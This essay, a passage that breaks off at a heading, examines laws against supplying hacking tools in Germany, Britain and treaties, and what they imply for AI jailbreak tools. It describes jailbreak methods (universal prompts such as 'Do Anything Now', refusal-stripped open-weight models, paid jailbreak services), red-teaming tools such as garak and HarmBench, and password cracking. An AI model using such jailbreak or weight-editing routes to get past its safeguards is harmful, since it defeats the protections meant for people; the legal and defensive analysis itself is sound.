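# Laws on publishing hacking tools and what they imply for AI jailbreak tools

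## Hacking tools, jailbreak tools and the parts of a legal ban

Most countries make it a crime to break into someone else's computer. Many also criminalise producing or supplying software for breaking in, some require a licence to export it, and United States copyright law forbids trade in tools that defeat digital locks. These rules all face the same difficulty, which is that the people who defend computers find weaknesses by attacking them with much the same software that criminals use.

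Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the same difficulty has arisen with artificial intelligence. Companies build safeguards into their AI models to stop the models from helping with, for example, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Users, researchers and criminals look for ways around these safeguards, and some turn what they find into prompts, programs and services that other people can use. Legislators considering restrictions on these tools can draw on about 25 years of experience with laws against hacking software.

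### One program, two kinds of user

A well-run computer system stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back. A password cracker rapidly guesses passwords, hashing each guess and checking whether it matches a stored hash. John the Ripper is one of the best-known crackers. Its maker, Openwall, says in *John the Ripper password cracker* that its primary purpose is to detect weak passwords on Unix, a family of operating systems. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists it in *John the Ripper Password Cracker* as a tool for auditing and recovering passwords, but does not endorse it.

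Password-cracking tools have legitimate uses, such as official security tests. The inspector general of the US Department of the Interior tried to crack its employees' passwords and recovered 18,174 of 85,944, or 21 per cent, as the DOI Office of Inspector General reported in *DOI Cybersecurity Threats*. These included passwords for 288 accounts with elevated privileges and 362 accounts that belonged to senior officials. According to Federal Times' *1 in 5 government passwords were cracked by Interior's own hack* (2023), the testers used open-source software, spent less than $15,000 and had 16 per cent of the passwords within 90 minutes. The department accepted the inspector general's eight recommendations. It seems the results of a test can be as sensitive as the tool. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported on a similar test but withheld the findings from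 the public, citing a risk of "circumvention of law" in the USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA's Management of Password Security* (2025).

Intruders also crack passwords. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives examples in *Password Cracking*. The espionage group Salt Typhoon stole configuration files from network devices and cracked the weakly protected passwords in them. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, for the cracking. MITRE advises defenders to watch for John the Ripper and a similar program, Hashcat, running soon after someone has copied password data, though an auditor's test could well trigger the same alert.

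A penetration-testing framework covers much more of an intruder's work than a password cracker does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines penetration testing as the simulation of cyberattacks by authorised experts or AI systems to find weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. The security company Rapid7 owns and maintains one such framework, Metasploit, which supplies many exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Rapid7 promises customers in *Free Penetration Testing Tool* that they can turn attackers' "own weapons against them".

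Attackers use Metasploit too. In *2025 Year in Review*, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) counted the command servers of the offensive security tools it tracks. Operators use these servers to control computers they have already broken into. Metasploit accounted for more than 10 per cent of the servers in 2025, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product whose source code leaked long ago, accounted for more than half. Hired testers may also run command servers, so the count does not measure crime, but the company judges that most of the tools on its list have had both legitimate and malicious users.

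A dual-use tool is software that serves both attackers and the people who test or defend systems. The code of John the Ripper is the same whether an inspector general or a spy runs it. The two uses differ in who runs the program, on whose data and with whose permission, and a supplier often knows none of this when supplying the tool. MITRE's catalogue separates tools from malware by the maker's aim, and its *Tool* entry covers software that attackers use but that its makers did not intend for malicious purposes. This distinction would be harder to apply in court than in a catalogue, and Recorded Future admits that the intended users of some tools it tracks remain unclear.

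### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teaming

A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI model from giving certain outputs. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2026 that it combines classifiers and safety training with access controls and offline monitoring of use. Access controls and monitoring are safeguards only in a looser sense. Monitoring, for example, may catch misuse after the model has already answered.

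A jailbreak is an input or method that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Published definitions tend to be narrower. Both Anthropic and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limit the term to ways of prompting. That suits a chatbot that people can reach only through a company's servers, but it suits an open-weight model less well. Anyone can download such a model, alter its parameters to remove the refusals, and then ask in plain words. A statute that used the narrow definition would not cover this method.

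Jailbreaks range from those that unlock a single answer to those that unlock nearly everything. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests. One example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days. The term can also describe a method that works across one whole class of blocked requests, such as those about cyberattacks. Hayum and Anthropic have each proposed a scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is.

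Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it in order to find and fix its weaknesses. For an AI model, much of this involves trying to jailbreak it. Developers do this themselves, pay outsiders for reports of successful attacks, and let government institutes test models before release. The work is repetitive, which partly explains why testers want software to do it. Hayum cites a result from January 2026 in which red teamers found no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, or roughly one attempt every half-minute.

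Anthropic acknowledges that it set the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. A system administrator with a lawful question may therefore look for a jailbreak, as testers and criminals do.

### Five kinds of jailbreak tool

A jailbreak tool is a prompt collection, program or service that makes jailbreaks easier to find, repeat or use. Prompt collections are the simplest kind. Hobbyists share them on forums, and researchers compile them for study. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, for example, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online. They said they wanted to describe the prompts and measure how well they worked.

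Automated testing libraries send test prompts to a model in bulk and record the failures. The chip maker NVIDIA maintains one, garak, with outside contributors. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* says the tool checks whether an application built on a language model "can be made to fail in a way we don't want", and compares it to Metasploit. Garak has more than 190 tests, which cover jailbreaks as well as subjects such as misinformation and data leaks. The project's website, NVIDIA's *garak*, explains the free release as an attempt to lift the "LLM security poverty line", presumably the level below which an organisation cannot afford to test.

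A benchmark suite fixes a set of forbidden requests and a scoring method so that researchers can compare how well different models resist jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and its university partners released one such suite, HarmBench, in 2024. Academic researchers published another, JailbreakBench, the same year. It stores successful jailbreak prompts, so it is also a prompt collection.

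Paid services resell jailbroken access to customers who need no skill. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of one such service, a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that they sold stolen access to its AI services and a way to make images those services would refuse to produce.

Altered models are open-weight models that someone has changed so that they no longer refuse, and then published. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, is known for one such series, Dolphin. Hartford says he wants to leave the choice of limits to whoever deploys the model, and he advises deployers to add their own safeguards before offering it to the public. Once a copy is on a private machine, the original developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

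These kinds overlap. The jailbreak prompt "Do Anything Now" appears in the collection by Shen and colleagues and, in several versions, among garak's tests, and a paid service could use it too. A law banning the prompt's text would affect the collection, garak and any paid service that used it.

### Punishing supply instead of the break-in

The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime obliges the states that join it to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right". The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, drew up the treaty. Its explanatory report says that access is lawful if the owner authorised it, for instance to test the system. A court judging an intrusion can therefore examine which machine was entered, when, and whether its owner consented.

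The treaty makes supplying a hacking tool a separate and independent offence, so a seller can be guilty even if no buyer ever uses the tool. Because there may be no break-in to examine, the court must decide what the program is for and what the supplier intended others to do with it.

The drafters had an economic reason for criminalizing this earlier step. Intruders often need tools, so they have a strong incentive to buy them, which may create a black market in their production and distribution. The drafters concluded that criminal law should act "at the source". The Council pointed to precedents in the 1929 Geneva Convention on counterfeit currency and in European rules of 1998 that protect services such as pay television. Targeting suppliers also has practical advantages, because one supplier can equip thousands of intruders, and a supplier who advertises is probably easier to find than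 an intruder.

The comparison with counterfeiting is weaker than it looks, because any large organisation has an honest use for a password cracker, while hardly anyone outside the printing of money has one for a banknote plate. The explanatory report itself ranks effective security measures above criminal law as a protection against intrusion. Those measures depend on testing, which requires tools, so a supply ban that frightens testers can weaken the more effective protection in order to strengthen the criminal law.

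The treaty makes supplying a tool an offence only if the tool is for the crimes of illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. It is much less obvious that a person who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary paid account commits any of these crimes. A supply ban needs an underlying wrong, so legislators might have to define what is wrong with jailbreaking before they ban jailbreak tools.

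### Four questions for any ban

Like anyone drafting a ban on tools, the treaty's drafters had to decide which tools to cover, which acts to forbid, what state of mind to require and which exceptions to allow.

The treaty's drafters rejected a ban limited to devices made exclusively for crime. It would have left every dual-use tool legal, but they thought prosecutors could almost never prove that a device had no other purpose. They also rejected a ban on all devices, under which guilt would have depended on intention alone. After long debate, they settled on devices that are, objectively, "designed, or adapted, primarily" for committing an offence. This is a purpose test, which depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do, and the drafters expected it to exclude dual-use devices in most cases. The test is hard to apply to Metasploit, because its exploits do exactly what an intruder's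 would but its maker sells them for defence. The treaty also covers passwords, access codes and similar data, so a ban can cover things other than programs. This matters for jailbreaks because a jailbreak may be a paragraph of English.

The banned acts are producing, selling, procuring for use, importing, distributing and otherwise making available. Making available includes placing a tool online and even compiling links that help people reach it. Possession is also an offence, though a state may require a person to hold a certain number of items before they are liable. A ban on possession covers a tester who never shares anything, while a ban on publication applies to an academic who publishes a data set but not to someone who buys a tool in secret. Export rules can apply even to a tool that is lawful in its home country.

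The treaty requires that the supplier not only act deliberately but also directly intend that someone use the device to commit one of the listed offences. An intention test is a legal test based on what the supplier meant or believed would be done with the tool, and legislators can make it harder or easier to meet. Suppose a programmer uploads a password cracker for system administrators, knowing that some criminals will download it. The programmer would not be liable under a requirement of direct intent, but might be under a rule that requires only that the supplier believed criminal use was likely.

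The treaty makes an exception for tools created for "authorised testing or the protection of a computer system". If a legislature puts such words in the definition of the offence, the prosecution will usually have to show that they do not apply, but if it makes them a statutory defence, which an accused person can rely on in court, a researcher may have to stand trial to benefit from them. Authorised testing also requires someone who can give permission. A company can give it for its own network, but for an open-weight model running on a researcher's own computer, the person with that power could be the developer, the researcher or nobody.

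Governments have answered these four questions quite differently, and their experience is relevant to two larger questions. The first is how bans on hacking tools affected attackers and the researchers who needed the same software. The second is whether any version of such a ban would suit jailbreak tools, given that the safeguards belong to an AI company and the person harmed is usually someone else.

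## Germany's ban on hacking tools and the treaty behind it

In 2007 Germany made it a crime to supply certain hacking tools, under section 202c of its Criminal Code, as part of a law implementing the Cybercrime Convention. The ban depends heavily on a purpose test. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained how to apply that test, so German law shows in some detail how far such a test protects people who defend computers.

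### Article 6 and the texts that copied it

Article 6 of the treaty, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), covers devices, programs, passwords and access codes, but only devices and programs must be "designed or adapted primarily" for an offence. Passwords are not designed for crime, so a person who supplies one is liable only if they intend someone to use it for one of the computer crimes the treaty lists. For a program, the prosecution must prove both that intent and that the program was designed or adapted primarily for such a crime.

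The clause on authorised testing excludes liability whenever the act is "not for the purpose of committing an offence", and authorised testing is only an example. A lecturer who hands out a scanning program for a class exercise has no criminal purpose, so the clause would apply even if no system owner had given permission. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* treats even "cracking-devices" as legitimate if a company makes them to test its own products.

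States can also opt out of most of Article 6. A state that does so must still punish the sale, distribution or making available of passwords and access codes, but it need not ban hacking software. According to the explanatory report, the drafters allowed this because states disagreed about whether the offence was needed for every kind of computer crime. The treaty also does not oblige states to punish a failed attempt to supply a tool.

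Members of the European Union have less freedom because Article 7 of Directive 2013/40 contains no opt-out. It requires them to criminalise the supply of the same kinds of programs and passwords, "at least for cases which are not minor", but does not cover possession. Recital 16, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, accepts that a tool particularly suitable for crime may have been made for a legitimate purpose. It therefore calls for direct intent, as the treaty does.

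The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Its Article 11, as annexed to the European Commission's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), repeats Article 6 almost word for word, including the purpose test, the testing clause and the opt-out. The differences are small and mostly broaden the offence. The UN text adds "obtaining" to the acts covered and electronic signatures to the access data, and it drops the provision that lets a state require possession of several items.

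That convention is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it, and that it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States had not signed. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), the signatories failed in January 2026 to settle the rules for the conference that will oversee the convention, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups.

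### Section 202c, element by element

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code took effect on 11 August 2007. It bans supplying or acquiring certain items in preparation for an offence under section 202a or 202b. Section 202a prohibits gaining unauthorised access to data that is meant for someone else and specially secured against such access, by overcoming that security. Section 202b prohibits intercepting private data transmissions by technical means. Other sections extend the ban by cross-reference to preparations for altering data and for computer sabotage.

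The ban covers passwords and other security codes, and computer programs whose purpose is to commit one of the offences. It prohibits producing these items, procuring them for oneself or someone else, selling them, handing them over, distributing them or otherwise making them accessible. It does not cover hardware or possession, and the treaty's opt-out permits both omissions. Leaving out possession protects people less than it might seem to, since anyone who downloads a program has procured it.

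Section 202c originally carried a maximum penalty of one year in prison or a fine. Directive 2013/40 later required a maximum of at least two years, and the current text, reproduced in lexmea's *Strafgesetzbuch*, provides for up to two years or a fine. Under a rule taken from the law on counterfeiting tools, people escape punishment if they voluntarily abandon the planned offence, remove the danger they created, and destroy the tools or surrender them to the authorities.

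The difficult word was *Zweck*, or purpose. A program's purpose could be what its author wanted it to do, what it does well, or what a particular user is doing with it. The English translation in the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Database of Legislation* reads "software for the purpose of the commission of such an offence", which might describe the supplier's purpose, whereas in the German text the purpose clearly belongs to the program.

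Statements from the legislative process did not settle whether section 202c covers dual-use tools. In its reasons for the bill, the federal government wrote that crime had to be only one of a program's objective purposes, not the sole one. On that view, the section might cover many dual-use tools. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected that the offence was very broad. The government replied that the ban did not cover programs that became criminal or legitimate tools only through their use.

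Parliament's legal affairs committee then held a hearing, where people from the computer industry raised the same concern. To prevent misunderstandings, the committee recorded its interpretation that section 202c applied only to programs made primarily for crime, as in Article 6, and that such a program had to be malware. But it recommended the bill without amendment, and the Bundestag passed it that way, so the word "primarily" appeared in the committee's report but not in the statute. At least one expert at the hearing, and several legal commentators afterwards, thought the wording did cover dual-use tools.

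### The Constitutional Court's decision of 2009

Some projects closed or moved abroad because of section 202c. Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), although none of them was being prosecuted. Three of its judges dealt with the cases together on 18 May 2009, in *2 BvR 2233/07*.

The first complainant ran a penetration testing company. His staff used dual-use tools and also collected programs from anonymous hacker forums. He suspected that some of these programs had been written for break-ins, and he argued that the ban made his business impossible.

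The second complainant was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave students security tools, including nmap, a program that gathers information about other computers on a network. Anyone could download the tools from his website. He told students that it was illegal to use them on other people's systems, but he assumed that a few did so anyway, and he had heard of cases. He thought he had to choose between neglecting his teaching duties and risking prosecution. The third complainant used Linux, a free operating system, and feared that installing nmap was a crime.

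All three complainants lost. Under German law, people can challenge a statute only if it affects them directly. A risk of punishment is enough, and that risk exists if a reasonably plausible reading of the statute covers what they do. The judges therefore had to interpret section 202c. They concluded that it did not cover any of the activities described, so the complainants faced no such risk and their complaints were inadmissible.

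Under their reading of "purpose", someone must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it to commit the listed offences. This intention must also show outwardly, either in the form of the program or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. A program's suitability for crime, even particular suitability, is not enough.

The judges supported this reading with dictionaries, which define purpose as something a person intends, and with other parts of the Criminal Code. The section on counterfeiting, for example, covers equipment that is suitable for forgery. Lawyers generally read even that section narrowly, to exclude a good colour copier, which can forge banknotes but has many other uses. Because the legislature used the word "purpose" in section 202c, the judges inferred that it wanted an even narrower offence. They added that equating purpose with suitability would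 breach the constitutional rule against punishing people beyond the wording of a criminal statute.

The test was easy to apply to the professor and the Linux user. Both had shown that criminals could use nmap, but neither had pointed to any criminal intent among its developers. The professor had also called his programs "security analysis tools", which suggested a legitimate purpose.

The security company's case was harder because the judges accepted that some of the programs from hacker forums were probably made for crime, given where they came from and how they circulated. The ban could therefore cover the programs, but not what the company did with them. Section 202c applies only to someone preparing an offence, and a test ordered by the client is not unauthorised access. The company could obtain malware for its tests and share it internally, even if other visitors to the same forum had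 criminal plans. The judges advised testers to reduce any remaining risk by documenting their procedures and the client's permission.

That protection weakens when a tester shares the malware outside the company. The treaty requires direct intent, but the judges relied on the prevailing academic view that section 202c requires only conditional intent. A person has conditional intent if they expect someone to use the program for crime and accept that outcome, even without wanting it. The judges agreed with the justice ministry that a court could readily infer conditional intent if someone posted such a program openly on the internet. The treaty allows the stricter German approach because its list of offences is a minimum.

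Because the judges refused to hear the complaint, their decision does not bind the criminal courts as a full judgment would. They also left those courts to decide what counts as an outward sign of criminal intention. Even so, a criminal court would find it hard to punish someone merely for supplying a tool suitable for crime, since the judges said that reading the law this way would be unconstitutional.

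### What the purpose test leaves open

The test depends mainly on the purpose for which a program was written or altered. If a company writes a tool for hired testers and criminals later adopt it in large numbers, as happened with Cobalt Strike, the original program stays outside the ban, although a version that someone alters for crime may fall within it. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, objected in *EU considers hacking tools offences* (2012) that the test in the EU's proposed directive depended on the intention of a tool's designer and not on that of its supplier or user. Jisc warned that the test could even protect attackers who used ordinary network software. An attacker is still liable for the attack itself, however. A supplier who knowingly sells a legitimate tool to criminals does escape the ban, but a prosecutor might be able to charge the supplier with helping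 in a particular break-in.

The opposite case is a program written for crime that defenders later find useful. Its purpose does not change, so the defenders can rely only on their lack of criminal intent. This protects a testing company well if it keeps its malware to itself. It is a much less secure defence for a researcher who wants to publish a malware sample so that others can learn to detect it, because the researcher can expect some criminals to download it. A prosecutor would still need concrete evidence that the researcher accepted this outcome, but the researcher may not want to rely on that. The researcher would have little to worry about under the treaty, which requires direct intent.

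The judges said that modifying a program with criminal intent can bring it within the ban, but they did not say whether a harmless modification can take it out. The law is therefore also unclear for a defender who rewrites a criminal's program, for instance by removing the part that does the damage. The rewritten version probably falls outside the ban if it is in substance a new program, but a small change might not be enough.

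Some programs give little evidence of their purpose. An exploit that a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real may look much like one that a thief writes, and if the author is anonymous and doesn't advertise it, a court has only the code to go on. A jailbreak prompt copied from forum to forum would raise a similar problem. A careful criminal who does advertise can call the product a security tool. The professor's label counted in his favour, but it is hard to see how a court could rely much on labels if sellers knew that it did.

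A developer may also have two purposes at once. In its reasons for the bill, the government suggested that one criminal purpose among others was enough for the ban to apply, while the legal affairs committee insisted that the criminal purpose be the primary one. The judges quoted the committee with apparent approval, but they did not need to decide the point in the cases before them.

Two organisations told the court that the whole approach was mistaken. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, argued that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which someone uses it. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society for computer science, said that no technical method could determine a program's purpose. These objections are strong against a test that looks for purpose in the code, but weaker against the court's test, which starts with a person's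 intention and treats the code as evidence of it, as courts do with objects in other cases. Still, the objections explain why a programmer who reads section 202c without a lawyer may feel uncertain. In 2023 the Bundestag's research service still discussed security companies' test programs under their own heading as a problem under section 202c (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2023).

### Enforcement, and the Modern Solution case

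In an early attempt to test section 202c, the trade magazine TecChannel filed a criminal complaint in September 2007 against the Federal Office for Information Security, the government's cybersecurity agency. It did so because the agency's website directed readers to the password cracker John the Ripper. Prosecutors in Bonn did not bring a case. That was sensible, but it gave private testers little guidance, since nobody would expect a federal security agency to be preparing a break-in. Convictions for supplying a security tool under section 202c seem to be very rare, if there have been any.

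German researchers have had more reason to fear section 202a, the offence of gaining access to data. The main example is the Modern Solution case, which began in June 2021 and which Scherschel recounts in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case*. Modern Solution made software that connected small online shops to large marketplaces, and it kept the data of about 700,000 shoppers in a single database. The database password was the same for all of the company's customers and was stored unencrypted in a program file that anyone could download.

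A freelance IT consultant found the password while examining the software for one of these customers. He used it to connect to the database and saw other shops' data. When Modern Solution did not cooperate, he told a blogger who covered online retail. The company then fixed the flaw and reported both men to the police. The authorities dropped the case against the blogger, but in October 2021 they searched the consultant's home and took all his work equipment.

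In 2023 the local court in Jülich refused to try the consultant, ruling that the data had not been effectively protected. The regional court in Aachen overruled it and held that a password was sufficient protection. The Jülich court then convicted the consultant in January 2024 and fined him. The Aachen court dismissed his appeal that November, and in July 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne found no legal error. On 15 September 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear his complaint and gave no reasons.

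Much of the trial concerned whether the consultant had extracted the password with a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into readable code. The prosecution tried to prove that he had, while he said he had only opened the file in a text editor. The police had found traces of decompilation on his computers, but these dated from after the access for which he was on trial. The method made no difference to the Jülich judge, who considered it enough that the software had a password and that the consultant had read it from the file and used it to connect. A person can therefore commit the access offence with a text editor, a program that comes with every computer.

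The consultant's good intentions did not help him either. A researcher accused under section 202c can answer that no crime was in preparation, but section 202a covers anyone who intentionally gains unauthorised access by overcoming some protection, even if they don't want to steal or damage anything. The consultant had an assignment from a customer, but unlike the penetration testers in the 2009 decision, who had permission from the owners of the systems they attacked, he had no permission from the company that held the other customers' data. The Aachen court said that he could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realised he could see customer data he was not supposed to see, but he took screenshots to document the flaw.

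Prosecutors can also use a lawful tool as evidence. Scherschel reports that they repeatedly treated the decompiler on the consultant's computer as a sign of criminal behaviour, and that some judges agreed. Programmers have many ordinary uses for decompilers, and the 2009 reading of section 202c would not prohibit supplying one. But that reading does not stop prosecutors from citing a decompiler as evidence of a different offence.

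### An unfinished reform

In late 2024, the federal justice ministry (BMJ, 2024) published a draft bill that aimed to separate legitimate security research clearly from conduct that deserves punishment. Under the draft, access to data would no longer be unauthorised if a person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone responsible, such as the operator, the manufacturer or the federal security agency. The access also had to be necessary for finding the flaw. The bill would also have raised the penalties for serious attacks, such as those that endanger critical infrastructure.

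This might not have protected the Modern Solution consultant. He came across the flaw while working on a customer's software, so a court might have doubted that he connected to the database to find and report a flaw. It might also have asked whether all the screenshots were necessary.

The ministry deliberately left section 202c unchanged in its draft. It reasoned that if research was no longer an offence under section 202a, a researcher who obtained a tool for that research could not be preparing an offence. heise online's *The new cybercriminal law* said this might well be correct in law, but that the bill should say so explicitly because misunderstandings about section 202c were already circulating among researchers. heise online's *CCC* reported that the Chaos Computer Club also found the draft inadequate. The ministry's argument seems sound for someone who acquires a tool for their own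 research, but it is less complete for someone who publishes one, because the people who download it may not intend to report anything.

The governing coalition broke up in November 2024, and the draft never became law. The next coalition, of the conservative CDU and CSU and the Social Democrats, promised "legal certainty for IT security research" in its founding agreement. But the justice ministry had still not delivered on that promise when the head of the federal security agency called for protecting researchers from prosecution, according to heise online's *Hacker Paragraph*. In June 2026, Bitkom, the main association of the German digital industry, was still urging the government to resume the reform, according to its lobbying register entry, *Modernisierung des Computerstrafrechts* (2025).

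In August 2026 the Gesellschaft für Informatik published its own proposals, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends changing the law and also examines how people report flaws and how organisations respond. It notes that researchers face risks under trade secret and copyright law as well, so amending the Criminal Code alone might not be enough. In *Raus aus der Grauzone*, published the same month, Rudl (2026) called the reform overdue and wrote that well-meaning hackers in Germany must still expect legal consequences if they report a flaw. The Bundestag scheduled a vote on a government cybersecurity bill for 12 November 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*), but that bill came through the interior committee, while the promised reform of computer crime law is the justice ministry's task.

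## Judging the supplier's intention: Britain and the United States

In both Britain and the United States, a case against a supplier of hacking tools depends mostly on the supplier's state of mind. Section 3A of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to any "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, whatever it was designed for. Supplying one is a crime only if the supplier had a certain intention or belief about its use. American federal law has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, so prosecutors usually have to connect a supplier with other people's break-ins.

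### Section 3A and the word "likely"

Parliament created section 3A in 2006. It took effect in Scotland in October 2007 and in the rest of the United Kingdom a year later. The section makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, intending someone to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. These are unauthorised access (section 1), impairing a computer (section 3) and causing or risking serious damage (section 3ZA).

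It is also an offence to supply or offer an article "believing that it is likely" that someone will use it in this way. This rule does not cover making a tool, so a programmer who writes one and keeps it private commits an offence only if they intend a crime. The law also covers obtaining an article. At first this applied only to people who obtained one in order to pass it on, but in 2015 Parliament extended it to anyone who obtains one to commit an offence themselves. Each of these offences carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

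The belief limb goes well beyond the direct intent in the Cybercrime Convention, and beyond Germany's conditional intent, because the supplier need not accept the criminal use. A British supplier who deplores misuse, and warns against it on the download page, may still believe misuse is likely. Section 3A has no testing clause either. A tester who has the owner's permission commits no offence under section 1, so giving that person a tool is not supplying it for a crime. But this doesn't help someone who publishes a tool for anyone to download.

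The Act does not define "likely", and no appeal court seems to have settled whether the test applies to each copy of a program or to the program as a whole. Suppose 10,000 people download a free password cracker and one in a thousand uses it for a break-in. Any particular copy will almost certainly do no harm, yet the developer can be practically certain that some copies will. The developer is innocent if a court considers each copy separately, but if it considers the program as a whole, the developer of almost any popular security tool could be guilty.

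### How the guidance narrows the offence

This uncertainty worried penetration testers before the section took effect in England, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *UK prepares prosecutors for amended computer crime law*. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, tried to reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance.

The current version, in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors that suspicion is not belief and that possession alone is not an offence. They should look at what the article does and at what thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use it. For instance, did the suspect send it to a closed list of vetted security professionals, or post it openly? The guidance then lists five questions for deciding whether criminal use was likely:

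- Did someone develop the article primarily, deliberately and solely to commit a computer misuse offence?
- Is it widely available commercially, through legitimate channels?
- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installed base?
- How does the context of the offence compare with the article's original purpose?

These questions bring back much of the purpose test that Parliament left out. An established product such as Metasploit would do well on most of them. A researcher who posts a new exploit on a personal website would do much worse, because the exploit is not for sale, has no installed base and is available to everyone. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the original guidance generally acceptable but objected that asking about sales ignored how much software is free. The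 current guidance still asks about sales.

Prosecutors must also decide whether a case is in the public interest. The CPS later added factors for them to consider, including the damage to victims, financial gain and attempts to hide one's identity. None of the factors is whether the suspect was doing security research. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* complained that the revision fell short of what a network of academics and legal experts had recommended. CyberUp lobbies for a change in the Act, so it had a reason to criticise the guidance, but its complaint seems fair. Guidance influences which cases prosecutors bring, but it does not change the offence.

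### Prosecutions under section 3A

Only one of the sentencing case summaries in the CPS guidance mentions section 3A. Lewys Martin, who was under 21, pleaded guilty to offences under sections 1, 2, 3 and 3A. He had attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and targeted two private individuals, using one person's PayPal account without permission. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence and stressed the need for deterrence. Because Martin carried out attacks himself, the case shows little about how courts would treat someone who only supplied a tool.

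Adam Mudd was closer to a pure supplier. As a teenager he wrote a program that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic, used it himself and charged other people to use it. It was used in 1.7 million attacks. A judge sentenced him to two years' detention, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 21 months. The CPS lists his computer offences under sections 1 and 3, although press reports at the time also described a charge of supplying the program.

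Goncalo Esteves, from Essex, sold tools that disguised malware from antivirus programs, and ran a website where customers could check whether the disguise worked. He advertised on a hacking forum and helped customers over Skype. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to money laundering and two computer misuse offences, apparently under section 3A. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

All three men pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what "likely" means. No researcher seems to have been convicted merely for publishing a dual-use tool. British researchers say in surveys that they fear the Act, but much of that fear concerns unauthorised access under section 1.

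### The proposed defence for researchers

On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*. In May 2026 the government included changes to the Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. In *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the government promised to help security professionals "secure computer systems" but did not describe a defence.

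Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, made the most specific official statement in February 2026, telling a parliamentary committee that the government was developing a "limited defence" to the section 1 offence. Section 3A did not come up in the debate, which TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) reproduces. Nothing the government has published since suggests that the defence would cover suppliers.

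It might still help a few of them indirectly. By the German justice ministry's reasoning about section 202c, if the research is not a crime, supplying a tool for it is arguably not a crime either. As in Germany, that would not protect someone who publishes a tool for everyone.

Even that help would reach very few people, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which cites unnamed sources on the proposed terms. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the work in person and stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would also need to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people held, or 0.4 per cent of the cyber security workforce. The sources added that the proposals did not account for AI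 agents that search for flaws on their own.

Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that researchers had hoped for protection for all good-faith work. Ellis argued that tying the defence to certificates would favour large companies and "criminalise the individual, not the act". Officials reportedly fear that a broad defence would give attackers legal cover. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for conditions on researchers' conduct than for a nationality rule. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

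The same bill would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a person may do. Poireault (2026) reported in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* that an order could apply before there was enough evidence to prosecute, and that breaching it could lead to prison. If the orders cover people suspected under section 3A, a tool's publisher could face restrictions without a court deciding whether misuse was likely.

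As of early December 2026, there was no bill to check these reports against. Martin (2026) wrote on 26 November, in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, that the government expected to bring the bill forward in 2027. A senior police officer had told Poireault's magazine and other reporters to expect the risk orders in late 2027 or early 2028.

### How American prosecutors reach suppliers

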